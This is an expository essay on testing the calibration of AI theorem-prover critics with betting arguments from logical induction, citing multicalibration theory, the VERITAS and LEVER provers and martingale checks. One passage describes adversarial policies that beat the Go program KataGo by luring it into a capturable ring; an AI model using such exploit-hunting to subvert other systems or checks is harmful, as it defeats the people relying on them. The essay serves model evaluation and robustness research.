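Garrabrant and colleagues state the demand as a theorem on "recurring unbiasedness". Take an efficient program that lists sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. A betting rule decides how many shares wᵢ of φᵢ to buy, between 0 and 1. The rule may depend on the market's prices, as long as it does so continuously, and over the whole list it must buy infinitely many shares. Let Pᵢ be the price of φᵢ on day i, and let Tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if it isn't. The average bias of the prices after n sentences is

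Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ − Tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, with both sums running from i = 1 to n

For a logical inductor, this average comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. The buyer's average profit per share is the negative of this average. So no efficient rule, whether it buys or sells, can keep its average profit above a cent per share from some day onwards.

If the rule buys only when the price is near 80 cents, we get ordinary calibration, meaning that about 80 per cent of those sentences are true, provided the proportion settles down. Calibration alone is easy to fake. If too few of the sentences a reasoner puts at 80 per cent are true, it can raise the proportion by also putting 80 per cent on sentences it knows to be true. A rule that could recognise those sentences would profit from buying them, and the theorem covers every efficient rule.

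The bias returns to 0 infinitely often, but it need not stay there. When a long run of sentences shares one unpredictable answer, even the best forecaster looks badly biased for a while, as in the example of coin flips that each count for more than all the earlier ones combined. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the bias converges to 0 if the rule bets so rarely that an efficient program can settle each bet before the rule makes the next.

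### Why training removes some of these profits

A finite version of the bias has a close connection to how neural networks learn. Let p be the model's estimate for a statement and let y be 1 or 0, depending on how the bet settles. A betting rule w buys w shares, where w lies between −1 and 1 and a negative number means selling. Its average gain per statement is

g = average of w × (y − p)

Now change the model by adding g × w to each of its estimates. The average squared error becomes

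average of (y − p − gw)² = average of (y − p)² − 2g × g + g² × (average of w²)

Since w² is at most 1, the error falls by at least g². Some of the new estimates may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, but moving those to the nearer endpoint brings them closer to y. A rule that earns 10 cents per statement therefore gives a correction that lowers the squared error by at least 0.01.

By the same argument, if no correction of this form lowers the error by more than 0.0001, no rule in the family earns more than a cent per statement on average. Gradient descent adjusts a network to lower its error, so a trained network should already have made the corrections it can easily represent.

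The bound is weak for rules that bet rarely. Suppose the estimates are 0.3 too low on a tenth of the statements and right on the rest. A rule that buys one share of each underrated statement earns 0.03 per statement overall, so the bound guarantees an error reduction of only 0.0009. Adding 0.3 to the low estimates would reduce the error by 0.009, which training could still neglect if such statements are scarce.

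A model is multicalibrated for a family of rules if the gain g is small for every rule in that family. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) as a protection against discrimination. For example, a system that predicts loan repayments should be right on average within each of many overlapping groups of applicants, as well as over all applicants. They also showed how to correct a finished predictor until it is multicalibrated.

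Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, asked when ordinary training would make that correction unnecessary. Their theorem concerns networks with n nodes and betting rules that a network with k nodes can compute from the statement and the model's estimate. Fix a distribution of examples and a small number α. Then for every size n, with at most (k + 2)/α exceptions, any n-node network whose squared error is within ε of the best that n nodes can achieve has

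|g| ≤ √(α + ε)

for every such rule. The network may be far from the truth, as long as no other network of its size does much better.

The proof adds the betting rule to the network. If a k-node rule earns g, then a network with k + 2 more nodes can compute the original estimate, the rule and the correction, which lowers the error by g². So either the original network was not close to the best for its size, or k + 2 extra nodes substantially lower the best achievable error at that size. That error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so it can drop by more than α at only a limited number of sizes.

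The number of exceptions can be large. To limit every 100-node bettor's profit to 2 cents per statement, we can set both α and ε to 0.0002, which allows 510,000 exceptional sizes. The theorem may then guarantee nothing for a network with fewer than 510,000 nodes. Błasiok and colleagues show that adding a small penalty for size to the training objective removes the exceptions. They also extend the result from squared error to cross-entropy, the usual objective for training language models.

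The theorem assumes that training comes close to the lowest possible error, with unlimited data and computation, and does not show that gradient descent achieves this. Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee that training automatically produces multicalibration. It also concerns a single fixed distribution, so, like the bound from Sonoda and colleagues, it gives no guarantee for identities much larger than those the critic trained on. A bettor who studies the finished model before choosing which statements to bet on also changes the distribution.

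The labels matter as much as the distribution. If a critic's training data count every timeout as a failure, low error makes its scores unbiased estimates of whether the prover will finish in time, and therefore biased estimates of whether the statement is true. The theorem does not apply to the critics in AlphaProof and NanoProof, because their scores are not probabilities.

Researchers have measured multicalibration in trained models, though not in provers. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* compares models ranging from decision trees to fine-tuned language models with 90 million parameters, on tables, images and text. It finds that models that are well calibrated without correction tend to be fairly well multicalibrated too. This loosely fits the theorem, but such studies only test groups that researchers thought of in advance.

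### What a buyer would have earned from the VERITAS critic

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public record for testing a prover's estimates against results. Its prover uses general-purpose language models with no further training. It first samples five whole proofs. If they all fail, it repairs what it can with fixed tactics, then searches for up to ten rounds, using Lean's error messages from earlier attempts to write six new ones in each round.

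Before the search starts, the critic sees the theorem, the failed attempts and the results of checking them in Lean. It is told that the prover retries about ten times, and it estimates the probability that the prover will succeed. The same language model serves as both critic and prover, so each model is in effect forecasting its own success. Acharya and colleagues ran the system on the 244 test problems of MiniF2F with two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and published how many theorems the search solved at each level of the critic's estimate.

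A share here pays a dollar if the search succeeds. The estimates are reported in bands, so we can only bound what a buyer would have paid. In the table, we combine the two models' results and assume that a bettor bought one share in every theorem.

| Critic's estimate | Theorems | Solved | Total cost of the shares | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 52 | 3 | $0 to $5.20 | −$2.20 to $3.00 |
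| 0.1 to 0.3 | 25 | 12 | $2.50 to $7.50 | $4.50 to $9.50 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 28 | 23 | $8.40 to $16.80 | $6.20 to $14.60 |
| 0.6 and above | 31 | 25 | $18.60 to $31.00 | −$6.00 to $6.40 |

Buying one share in each theorem the critic rated between 0.1 and 0.6 would have earned at least $10.70 on 53 shares, or about 20 cents a share. By the argument about squared error, adding 0.2 to each of those 53 estimates would have lowered the critic's average squared error on them by at least 0.04. The critic is good at spotting theorems the search will probably fail to solve, since the search solved only 3 of the 52 rated below 0.1. It is much worse at grading the rest, since the search solved 82 per cent of the theorems rated between 0.3 and 0.6 and 81 per cent of those rated higher.

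To test whether this could be luck, suppose every estimate in the 0.1 to 0.3 band had been exactly 0.3 and correct, which is the assumption that most favours luck as an explanation. Then 12 or more successes in 25 would happen about 4 per cent of the time. If every estimate in the next band had been a correct 0.6, 23 or more successes in 28 would happen about 1 per cent of the time. The results from either model alone are weak evidence. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 5 of 11 in the lower band, and a correct 0.3 would produce 5 or more about one time in five.

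Those calculations wrongly treat the 53 results as independent. Both models worked on the same problems, so the 53 bets may cover as few as 31 different theorems, and a theorem that is easier than it looks can count as two surprises. Pooling also mixes two critics that may err in different ways. Finally, the choice to buy between 0.1 and 0.6 comes from looking at the results, which a real bettor couldn't do before betting.

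The search budgets are a smaller problem for these two bands. Theorems rated below 0.1 got only two rounds. The rest could have up to ten, which matches what the critic was forecasting, although a limit of ten minutes per theorem sometimes ended the search early. Theorems that hit that limit got a second try, which added three successes for GPT-6 Luna and none for Claude Haiku 5.5. Without those three, the buyer would still have earned more than $7.70.

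For theorems the critic rated below 0.1, the low estimate partly caused the low success rate, because it reduced the budget. The reduction probably prevented few proofs, since other provers that used their full budget on these theorems solved at most two of them with either model. Without the critic, the system solved one more theorem with Claude Haiku 5.5 and five more with GPT-6 Luna.

Running the search again would not have added much evidence about the critic. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the first samples left 69 theorems open. Over three runs, the search solved 34 of them every time and 27 never, so the outcome changed between runs for only 8. With GPT-6 Luna, it changed for 11 of 95. For this prover, most of the uncertainty is about which theorems it can solve and very little is about luck during the search, so a test needs more theorems.

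None of this conflicts with the theorem about training, because this critic was not trained. It is a language model that answers a prompt and gets no feedback from earlier results. Acharya and colleagues suggest training a critic on the search logs as a next step. If they do, the profit of 20 cents a share should be among the first to disappear, because a betting rule can earn it using only the estimate.

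The critic also judges whether a theorem is false as stated, which is closer to an estimate of truth. It marked 9 theorems as false with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 12 with GPT-6 Luna. The search proved one of these 21, so that verdict was wrong. The other 20 remain open, and a tester could try to prove their negations in Lean.

### Bettors that see only surface features

The simplest betting rule uses only the estimate, and even that can be enough to profit against some general-purpose models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and Huang, 2026) asked 15 leading language models to answer questions and state their confidence, then scored them by average squared error (the Brier score). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

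Someone who says 50 per cent every time always scores exactly 0.25, whatever the answers are, so we can work out what a bettor could earn from the weakest model. Let q be any rival forecast for the same events. A bettor who buys q − p shares of each has an average gain of

½ × (error of p − error of q + average of (q − p)²)

The last term is never negative, so the bettor earns at least half the difference between the errors. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with q = 0.5, this minimum is nearly 6 cents a question, even though the bettor reads none of the questions and only bets against the model's confidence.

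A better bettor can use visible features of the statement. For a prover, these would include its length, the number of variables and assumptions, the symbols in it, and the collection it came from. One useful feature is subtraction of natural numbers, because Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 there, and this makes some innocent-looking formal statements false. The test could run as follows:

1. Record the critic's estimates for several thousand statements, including negations and deliberately damaged versions of true statements.
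2. Settle each statement with Lean, using far more computation than the critic's own prover gets.
3. On half of the statements, fit a small formula that predicts the result from the estimate and the surface features. Call its output q.
4. On the other half, buy q − p shares of each statement and record the average gain.
5. Repeat with a formula that uses only the estimate, and compare the two gains.

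If the bettor profits in step 5, the critic's scale is wrong, as in VERITAS. Any extra profit in step 4 comes from surface information that the critic did not use or used wrongly. The two halves should not contain versions of the same problem, or the formula may memorise answers. With one-share bets, detecting a true gain of 5 cents per bet takes around 400 independent results, and detecting 1 cent takes around 10,000. MiniF2F has 488 problems, so a test on it can detect only large faults.

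How to interpret a profit depends on what the share pays out on, because a critic can legitimately use a statement's wording to forecast whether the search will succeed, but not to estimate whether the statement is true.

A critic that relies on surface features may also pass this test if those features happen to predict the truth in the collection. Testing it on the damaged statements reveals this reliance. On a collection with equal numbers of true identities and false twins, a critic that gives 0.95 to the true ones and 0.93 to the false ones loses 44 cents a share on average to a bettor who sells everything.

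Acharya and colleagues' results show that one surface feature, the source of a problem, is quite informative about success. Summed over the two models, the first five samples left 68 algebra and number theory problems unsolved, and VERITAS solved 50 of them, or 74 per cent. They also left 71 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions and the International Mathematical Olympiad, of which it solved 26, or 37 per cent. A bettor who knew only the source would therefore make quite different forecasts for the two groups, but would profit only if the critic's estimates did not already account for the difference. The published tables don't break those estimates down by source, but the per-theorem results are public, so checking this might need no new experiments.

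Bettors who can read the model's reasoning have a further advantage. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied estimates of the probability that answers by Qwen3-8B, a general language model, were correct. They had already corrected these estimates to be right on average within each topic. Among computer security answers with estimates between 0.7 and 0.8, the average estimate was 76.1 per cent, while 74.7 per cent of the answers were correct, so someone betting on the topic as a whole could earn about a cent.

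They then split the answers by whether the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers. When it had, 50.0 per cent were correct, compared with an average estimate of 75.6 per cent. When it hadn't, 90.6 per cent were correct, compared with an average estimate of 76.4 per cent. A bettor who sold shares in the first group and bought shares in the second, at prices equal to the model's estimates, would have earned about 19 cents a share. Correcting the estimates for features of the reasoning as well as for topic lowered squared error by 4.5 to 15.0 per cent on four benchmarks.

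This test transfers easily to provers that write informal reasoning before the Lean proof. The bettor would not be very simple, though, since Fedorova and colleagues used another language model to label the reasoning. Logical induction allows such bettors, because its traders include every efficient program, but a tester has to decide whether losing to another language model counts as the same failure as losing to small formulas.

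### Training a model against a bettor

If bettors can find a model's faults, those faults can be used in training. Dragonevskiy tried this in 2026 on small general language models. His paper is a single-author preprint with no outside peer review, and he kept the dated success criteria himself instead of depositing them with a registry. His bettors look for guaranteed profits, so the experiments mainly test coherence, but they also show what goes wrong when nobody bets on outcomes.

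He first measured untrained models and decided beforehand that a typical guaranteed profit below 0.05 would make the project pointless. The typical profit was 0.024 or less for every model. In a later analysis, he found that most of the remaining profit came from asking the same question in two formats, one in Russian and one in English. The average profit from such pairs was 0.15 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.064 for the 7-billion one. His theorem about the usual training objective predicts this kind of disagreement.

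In the next experiment, he fine-tuned the smallest model for 1,000 steps on questions with known answers. One group of runs trained only on the answers, and the other added a penalty equal to the profit of the best possible bettor, who could trade a statement against its negation or one format against another. On new material, the typical profit from negations was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 without it.

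The penalty lowered accuracy in some of the runs. Average accuracy on facts was 79 per cent with the penalty and 86 per cent without it. On questions that required chaining comparisons, it was 70 per cent with the penalty and 95 per cent without it, with very large differences between runs. Half of the runs had collapsed into consistent but uninformative answers. Dragonevskiy found that the model either gave about 0.5 to everything or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. A bettor who looks only for guaranteed profits can't make money from either kind of collapse.

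To remedy this, he added a squared-error penalty on statements whose truth he knew, which amounts to letting someone bet on results as well. Over ten runs, the profit from negations fell to 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for runs trained only on the answers, and the profit from pairs of formats fell to 0.041, compared with 0.116. Accuracy on facts was 85 per cent, compared with 83 per cent in the comparison runs, and eight of the ten runs met his standard for avoiding collapse. In a later comparison, the squared-error penalty alone reduced the profit from negations to 0.118 but did not reduce the profit from pairs of formats, so most of the improvement in coherence came from the bettor.

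He also replaced the exact bettor with a small neural network that had to find profitable trades. Its inputs were prices and surface features, such as negation words and the overlap between two sentences. Half the available trades were decoys that paired unrelated statements. The share of its budget that the network put on genuine trades rose from about half to about 75 per cent, and the language model trained with it became about as coherent as the one trained with the exact bettor. This suggests that researchers do not have to list the logical relations by hand, though all the statements came from templates.

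The method was less reliable at 7 billion parameters. The profit from negations fell from 0.118 to 0, but in one of four runs accuracy on facts dropped close to chance. Two other penalty settings avoided this in a follow-up with two runs per setting.

The larger model's results also cast doubt on the first measurements. Before any of this training, most of its answers were already nearly certain. On Dragonevskiy's confidence scale, 0 means a probability of 0.5 and 1 means complete certainty. About nine-tenths of the model's answers on every type of question scored at least 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 or 0.05. A model that gives 0.99 to a claim and 0.01 to its negation is coherent whether or not the claim is true, so some of the apparent improvement with size came only from greater confidence. If many of the claims were false, selling them at 99 cents would quickly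 show that the confidence was unjustified.

For a prover, Lean's verdicts could play the part of the known facts, provided that they include refutations as well as proofs.

### Bettors who adapt

A fixed test set also doesn't account for a bettor who studies one model to find its worst mistakes. The best-known example of how much this can matter comes from the game of Go. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mostly by playing against itself, was far stronger than any human. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat it, and the opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against a version playing at superhuman strength. It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and capturing the ring before KataGo recognised the danger, rather than by playing well in general. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method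 and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. Some of the same researchers later tested that defence, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

A Go program's evaluation of a position is an estimate much like a critic's, and self-play had made it extremely accurate on the positions that self-play produces. The attackers won by steering games into positions unlike those. A bettor can do the same against a prover by choosing which statements to bet on. The analogy is limited because a Go opponent also makes half the moves, whereas a bettor cannot change whether a statement is true.

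The 2016 algorithm avoids this weakness because it reads every trader's strategy each day before choosing prices at which the traders combined can hardly gain. A finished prover, by contrast, has its weights fixed before the bettor starts looking for profitable trades. If its developers retrain it on the bettor's winning trades, the tester has to train a new bettor against the new version, because the old bettor's losses show only that the retraining fixed the errors that bettor had exploited.

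## When the prover's own estimates decide what gets proved

A bet on a mathematical statement pays out only after the statement is proved or refuted. In logical induction, the deductive process proves and refutes statements on a schedule that doesn't depend on the market's prices. In a prover with a critic, the critic's scores determine which goals are searched, and a goal that is never searched is never proved or refuted. The scores therefore affect what evidence will exist about their own accuracy.

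### Goals that nobody attempts

Suppose a prover generates an endless stream of goals of one kind. Its critic scores each goal 0.05, and the search skips everything below 0.1, although the prover could prove 40 per cent of these goals. A trader buys one share in each of the first thousand goals at 5 cents a share, $50 in all. If the prover attempted them all, 400 shares would pay a dollar each, and the trader would be $350 ahead even with every unproved goal counted as false. But the prover attempts none of them, so no proof has ruled out the world in which all thousand are false. In that world the trader has lost the whole $50, and each further purchase adds 5 cents to the loss.

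A cleverer betting strategy can't exploit these prices, even though they are 35 percentage points too low on average, because exploitation requires unlimited gains. As long as the price stays at 5 cents and no proved sentence links the goals, a trader who can lose at most $1 can hold at most 20 shares and gain at most $19 in any world. Selling is worse, because a seller risks 95 cents to make 5.

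Garrabrant and colleagues require only that a deductive process be a computable sequence of growing finite lists, so the lists can depend on a critic's scores. However, their theorems about learning concern processes that eventually rule out every world that contradicts the axioms, and a process that skips low-scoring goals forever might not do that. So when a prover satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to its own record of proofs, we learn little about the goals it skipped.

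Scores that are too high are easier to catch than scores that are too low. If the critic gives 0.9 to goals that the prover can rarely prove, the prover will try them and the failures will appear in the log. Scores that are too low don't show up like this, and they can look right because the prover fails on a reduced budget. This may have happened to a few of the theorems that the VERITAS critic rated below 0.1. If the training data also count timeouts as failures, a brief attempt on an underrated goal that times out will lower its score further.

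A tester can fix this by auditing a random sample of the skipped goals, say one in a hundred, giving each the full search budget whatever its score. Traders may bet on these goals after the tester announces them and before the search starts. On a thousand audited goals at 5 cents each, a buyer pays $50 and collects about $400, and this profit grows as long as the audits continue. The critic now fails a test that it would have passed on its own record, and the audit uses about 1 per cent of the compute needed to attempt every skipped goal.

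If a share pays out when the prover succeeds, rather than when the statement is true, the bets do settle, but they push the score the wrong way. Every skipped goal counts as unproved when the run ends, so a seller collects 5 cents on each. Training on these results would lower the score from 0.05 to 0, which is a perfectly accurate forecast for a goal the prover will skip. A score of 0.4 would also be accurate, because the search would then attempt the goals and prove 40 per cent of them. Betting doesn't favour either score, although the prover proves some of these goals only if the score is 0.4.

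Garrabrant and colleagues analyse the opposite case, a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day n is below some number p. They prove that a logical inductor's prices for such sentences converge to p, the only stable price, whereas a self-fulfilling forecast can have several. If p is 0.8, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

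### Scores before and after a search step

One check on a critic needs no settled goals at all. It comes from two theorems by Garrabrant and colleagues about what a logical inductor expects of its own later prices. Take an efficient program that lists sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, and let f(n) be some day after day n. The theorem on "no expected net update" says that as n grows,

(price of φₙ on day n) − (the price that the inductor expects, on day n, to give φₙ on day f(n)) → 0

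An inductor that prices a sentence at 30 cents today therefore does not expect to price it at 40 cents later, since that expectation would be a reason to price it at 40 cents now. By the self-trust theorem, the inductor's present probability for "φₙ is true and its later price is above p" is at least p times its present probability for "its later price is above p", up to an error that vanishes as n grows. The condition "above p" has to switch on gradually, for the same reason that traders must be continuous. In other words, conditional on more computation taking its price above 80 cents, the inductor already gives the sentence a probability of at least about 80 per cent.

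Both theorems are about expectations, but a tester can observe only how the scores change. Recurring unbiasedness connects expectations to observed changes because it also holds for a logical inductor's expectations of computable quantities, including its own later prices. So if an efficient rule selects sentences, perhaps by their current price, their average change in price must come arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often.

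For a prover, the tester records the critic's score for a goal before and after a search step. The average score over many goals or many random seeds should not change. If goals that start at 0.3 end up at 0.45 on average, a bettor can buy shares before the step and sell them after it, making an average of 15 cents a share without knowing whether any of the goals is provable. If the critic instead predicts the number of tactics still needed, its prediction should fall by one, on average, for each tactic along the path it recommends.

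Search can fail this check even when each of the critic's scores is right on average. Suppose four tactics lead to equivalent goals, each with a true chance of 0.3 of being proved, and the critic independently scores each goal 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability. The search passes the best of the four scores back up the tree. That score is 0.4 unless all four are 0.2, which happens one time in 16, so it averages about 0.39. The earlier goal then appears about 9 percentage points more likely to be proved, although its true chance hasn't changed.

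A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the reasoning of six general-purpose language models. The models worked through forecasting questions, statements of opinion from a Reddit forum, and decisions on whether a conference would accept a paper. Another model, usually GPT-4o, rated the belief expressed at each stage from 0 to 1. The Martingale Score is the slope of a regression of the change in belief on the starting belief. If the slope is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 tends to move up by 0.04 more than one that starts at 0.5.

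The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which one model reasoned step by step, so the models tended to move further towards whatever they already believed. The average slope per step was 0.037 on forecasting and 0.103 on opinions. On forecasting questions, larger slopes were associated with less accurate answers. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from 0.

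This is only suggestive for provers that write informal reasoning before the Lean proof, because He and colleagues did not test mathematics, their models are now old, and they did not systematically study reasoning learned through reinforcement learning, which many provers use. Their score also uses only the slope, so a critic whose scores all rise by 0.1 during search would get a perfect 0. A test of critics should therefore measure the average change as well. Random error in the starting score pushes the slope down, because an accidentally high score tends to fall back, so a negative slope is weaker evidence of a fault than a positive one.

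*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale condition to a model that answers the same question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. If the condition holds, the model's probabilities converge to a limit, which we can treat as its final belief. The same procedure would suit a prover that states probabilities, since rereading its own answers gives it no new information about the theorem.

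### How provers in 2026 allocate effort

Some recent provers use explicit estimates to decide when to stop. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, built a prover that breaks a problem into lemmas, proves the theorem from the lemmas, and then proves each lemma it used. After two failed attempts on any of these targets, a controller computes

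(predicted chance that the next attempt succeeds) − λ × (predicted cost of the attempt)

and continues only if the result is positive. Otherwise, the prover discards the whole breakdown and writes a new one. The user sets λ, the price of computation. The predicted cost is the average length of the attempts so far. The predicted chance comes from a logistic regression with three inputs: how similar the failed proofs are to one another, how varied Lean's error messages are, and how many attempts the prover has made.

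Rögnvaldsson and colleagues fitted this regression to runs in which every target had the same maximum number of attempts. No estimate had influenced which results they saw, so their training data do not have the problem of skipped goals. The problem would return if they retrained the controller on its own logs, because a target that the controller drops produces no further results.

On 43 test problems from PutnamBench, a collection of formalised university competition problems, the controller matched the solve rates of a fixed number of attempts per target with 28.9 per cent less computation on average. When it was given each target's true success probability instead of estimating it from failed proofs, the saving was 62.0 per cent. When Rögnvaldsson and colleagues added random noise to the true probabilities, the saving fell to 42.9 per cent at a noise level of 2 per cent and to 28.2 per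 cent at 5 per cent, about the same as with the learned estimate. Small errors probably matter this much because many decisions concern targets with success rates of only a few per cent. If the controller drops a target with an estimated success rate of 0.05 and a true rate of 0.1, it gives up a 65 per cent chance of a proof within ten more attempts.

*LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions even before the first attempt on a goal. Whenever the system breaks a goal into subgoals, a language model estimates, on a seven-step scale, how many dollars of computation each subgoal's proof will take. A decomposition's estimated cost is the sum of its subgoals' costs, and a goal's estimated cost is that of its cheapest decomposition. The search works only on the currently cheapest plan. As the search proceeds, the system moves its estimates towards the actual costs, and a failed attempt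 multiplies a goal's estimated cost by about 1.85.

LEVER's estimates can keep it from making the attempts that would settle them, as happened on a problem from the 1972 Putnam competition. LEVER priced the whole problem at $0.72. Its first decomposition had three subgoals with a total price of $1.54, so it discarded the decomposition without attempting any of them. The second had two subgoals priced at $0.91, and LEVER proved both. This run doesn't show whether the $1.54 estimate was right. Jain and colleagues say that such rejections are rare but that some waste money.

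LEVER also closes a goal when the model outputs a claim that the goal is false, with an informal reason. Lean does not check these claims, so a tester should not use them to settle bets.

Jain and colleagues compared the cost estimates with real costs on 64 goals, which is close to the before-and-after check. About a third of the estimates fell in the right step of the scale, and three-quarters fell within one step of it. On average, the estimates were too low by a factor of 1.53, so LEVER's estimates would predictably rise as the real costs became known. The comparison requires a real cost, so it can't cover goals that the search abandoned.

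Besides cost, LEVER can minimise a proof's "topical impurity", the number of library theorems it cites from outside the statement's subject, but the search became unstable when its estimates of impurity were too optimistic. Jain and colleagues first scored every open goal at 0, because a proof can always turn out to cite no such theorems. A fresh attempt then always looked purer than anything already found, so the search kept replacing decompositions with new ones and its graphs grew huge. Trying a goal normally corrects an optimistic estimate, but here each new attempt created more untested goals with perfect scores. Scoring every open goal at 4 citations, a fairly low value among goals with known results, solved the problem.

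Some optimism in a prover's estimates is deliberate. When LEVER minimises proof length, Jain and colleagues divide each length prediction by five so that the search keeps looking for shorter proofs. The original predictions had no systematic bias, so the division made them worse forecasts but more useful for guiding search. Tests of what a system predicts should use the numbers from before such adjustments.

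LEVER solved 96.3 per cent of 80 PutnamBench problems on a budget of $3 each, compared with 80.0 per cent for a strong agent that works in a single long conversation, and it cost 34 per cent less. This is only weak evidence that LEVER's estimates are good, because Jain and colleagues attribute the savings to its shorter conversations, which more than halved the text the model had to reread.

### A theory for agents that choose

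Logical induction does not specify which goals to attempt. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) address choice in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. In each round t, an agent picks one option from a list, gives an estimate eₜ of its reward, and then receives the reward rₜ, with both values between 0 and 1. The theory does not define rewards for the options not taken.

Oesterheld and colleagues explain this with a choice between two options. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the first option always seems to have missed a reward of 1, but an agent that takes the second gets nothing. If we judged agents by the rewards they missed, no deterministic agent would do well here. An agent that meets their criterion learns to take the 0.5.

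The criterion compares the agent with a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option in every round and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- It does not overestimate, so the average of eₜ − rₜ is at most 0 in the limit.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The total of (reward − promise) over these tests must fall without limit, or the agent may not go on rejecting the hypothesis.

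Suppose a prover attempts one goal per round and gets a reward of 1 for each proof. It attempts only goals of a familiar kind, proves 20 per cent of them, and estimates its reward at 0.2 per round. It could prove 40 per cent of a kind that it neglects. The hypothesis "attempt a neglected goal and expect 0.35" promises more than the prover's estimate in every round, so the prover has to test it. The tests earn 0.4 on average, 0.05 more than promised. As long as the prover can't choose to test on goals it will fail to prove, the running total of reward minus promise therefore rises, whereas it would have to fall for the prover to reject the hypothesis. So the prover must raise its estimate to at least 0.35 in all but finitely many rounds. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn at least that much on average, which it can't do from familiar goals alone.

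If the prover succeeded on 80 per cent of familiar goals, it would never have to test the hypothesis, and its beliefs about the neglected kind of goal could stay wrong forever. The criterion only rules out neglect that reduces the agent's reward. Satisfying it therefore takes less work than a random audit, but a tester who wants the scores themselves to be accurate still needs the audit.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by running an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that sums to infinity over time, although the total paid out per round shrinks to 0. A good hypothesis that starts out poor therefore eventually gets another chance, while one that keeps breaking its promises stays poor. The agent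 needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, a smaller overhead than that of the 2016 algorithm for logical induction. But this guarantee too holds only in the limit, and the tests may become extremely rare.

Two features limit what we can conclude about provers from the theory. It judges each choice by its immediate reward, so a prover gets no extra credit for proving a lemma that will help with a hundred later theorems. It also doesn't require the agent's estimates to be coherent, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could require this.

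Choosing goals instead by maximising expected reward under a logical inductor's probabilities fails because the inductor may have unreasonable beliefs about actions it never takes. Occasional random choices would solve the problem, but Oesterheld and colleagues are reluctant to require them of every rational agent. A prover's developers have less reason to object, because an occasional random attempt takes only some computation and gives them results for goals the critic would have skipped.

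## Whether trained systems make a theory of logical uncertainty unnecessary

The developers of GPT-f, AlphaProof and LEVER did not start from a theory of logical uncertainty, and their systems prove theorems anyway. This suggests an argument against bothering with the theory:

1. Trained systems already guess well about mathematics that nobody has proved.
2. Their guesses improve as developers add data and computation.
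3. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed is far too slow to use.
4. So an explicit theory of logical uncertainty is unnecessary.

In the forum post *Yeonwoo Kim's Shortform*, Kim explains the neglect of logical inductors roughly by saying that companies would rather spend computation on larger models than on auditing them, and accept that the models will sometimes make things up. Kim connects this with *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton's essay on how general methods that exploit more computation keep outperforming other approaches in AI research.

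Nobody disputes that the logical induction algorithm is too slow to use. The claims about guessing are doubtful, and so is the inference that the theory is unnecessary because the algorithm is unusable.

### What the 2026 results in mathematics show

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, was about 5 per cent when it launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 problems. It had then solved the last problem that no AI system had managed. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers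 written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026).

No system could get this far by trying proofs at random, so these models must be good at telling promising steps from hopeless ones. That is a form of guessing, and it supports the argument. But a Tier 4 score only counts correct answers, so a model that assigned 55 per cent confidence to each answer would score the same as one that gave the same answers with 99 per cent confidence. And a theorem with a valid Lean proof is true whatever probability the model assigned to it beforehand.

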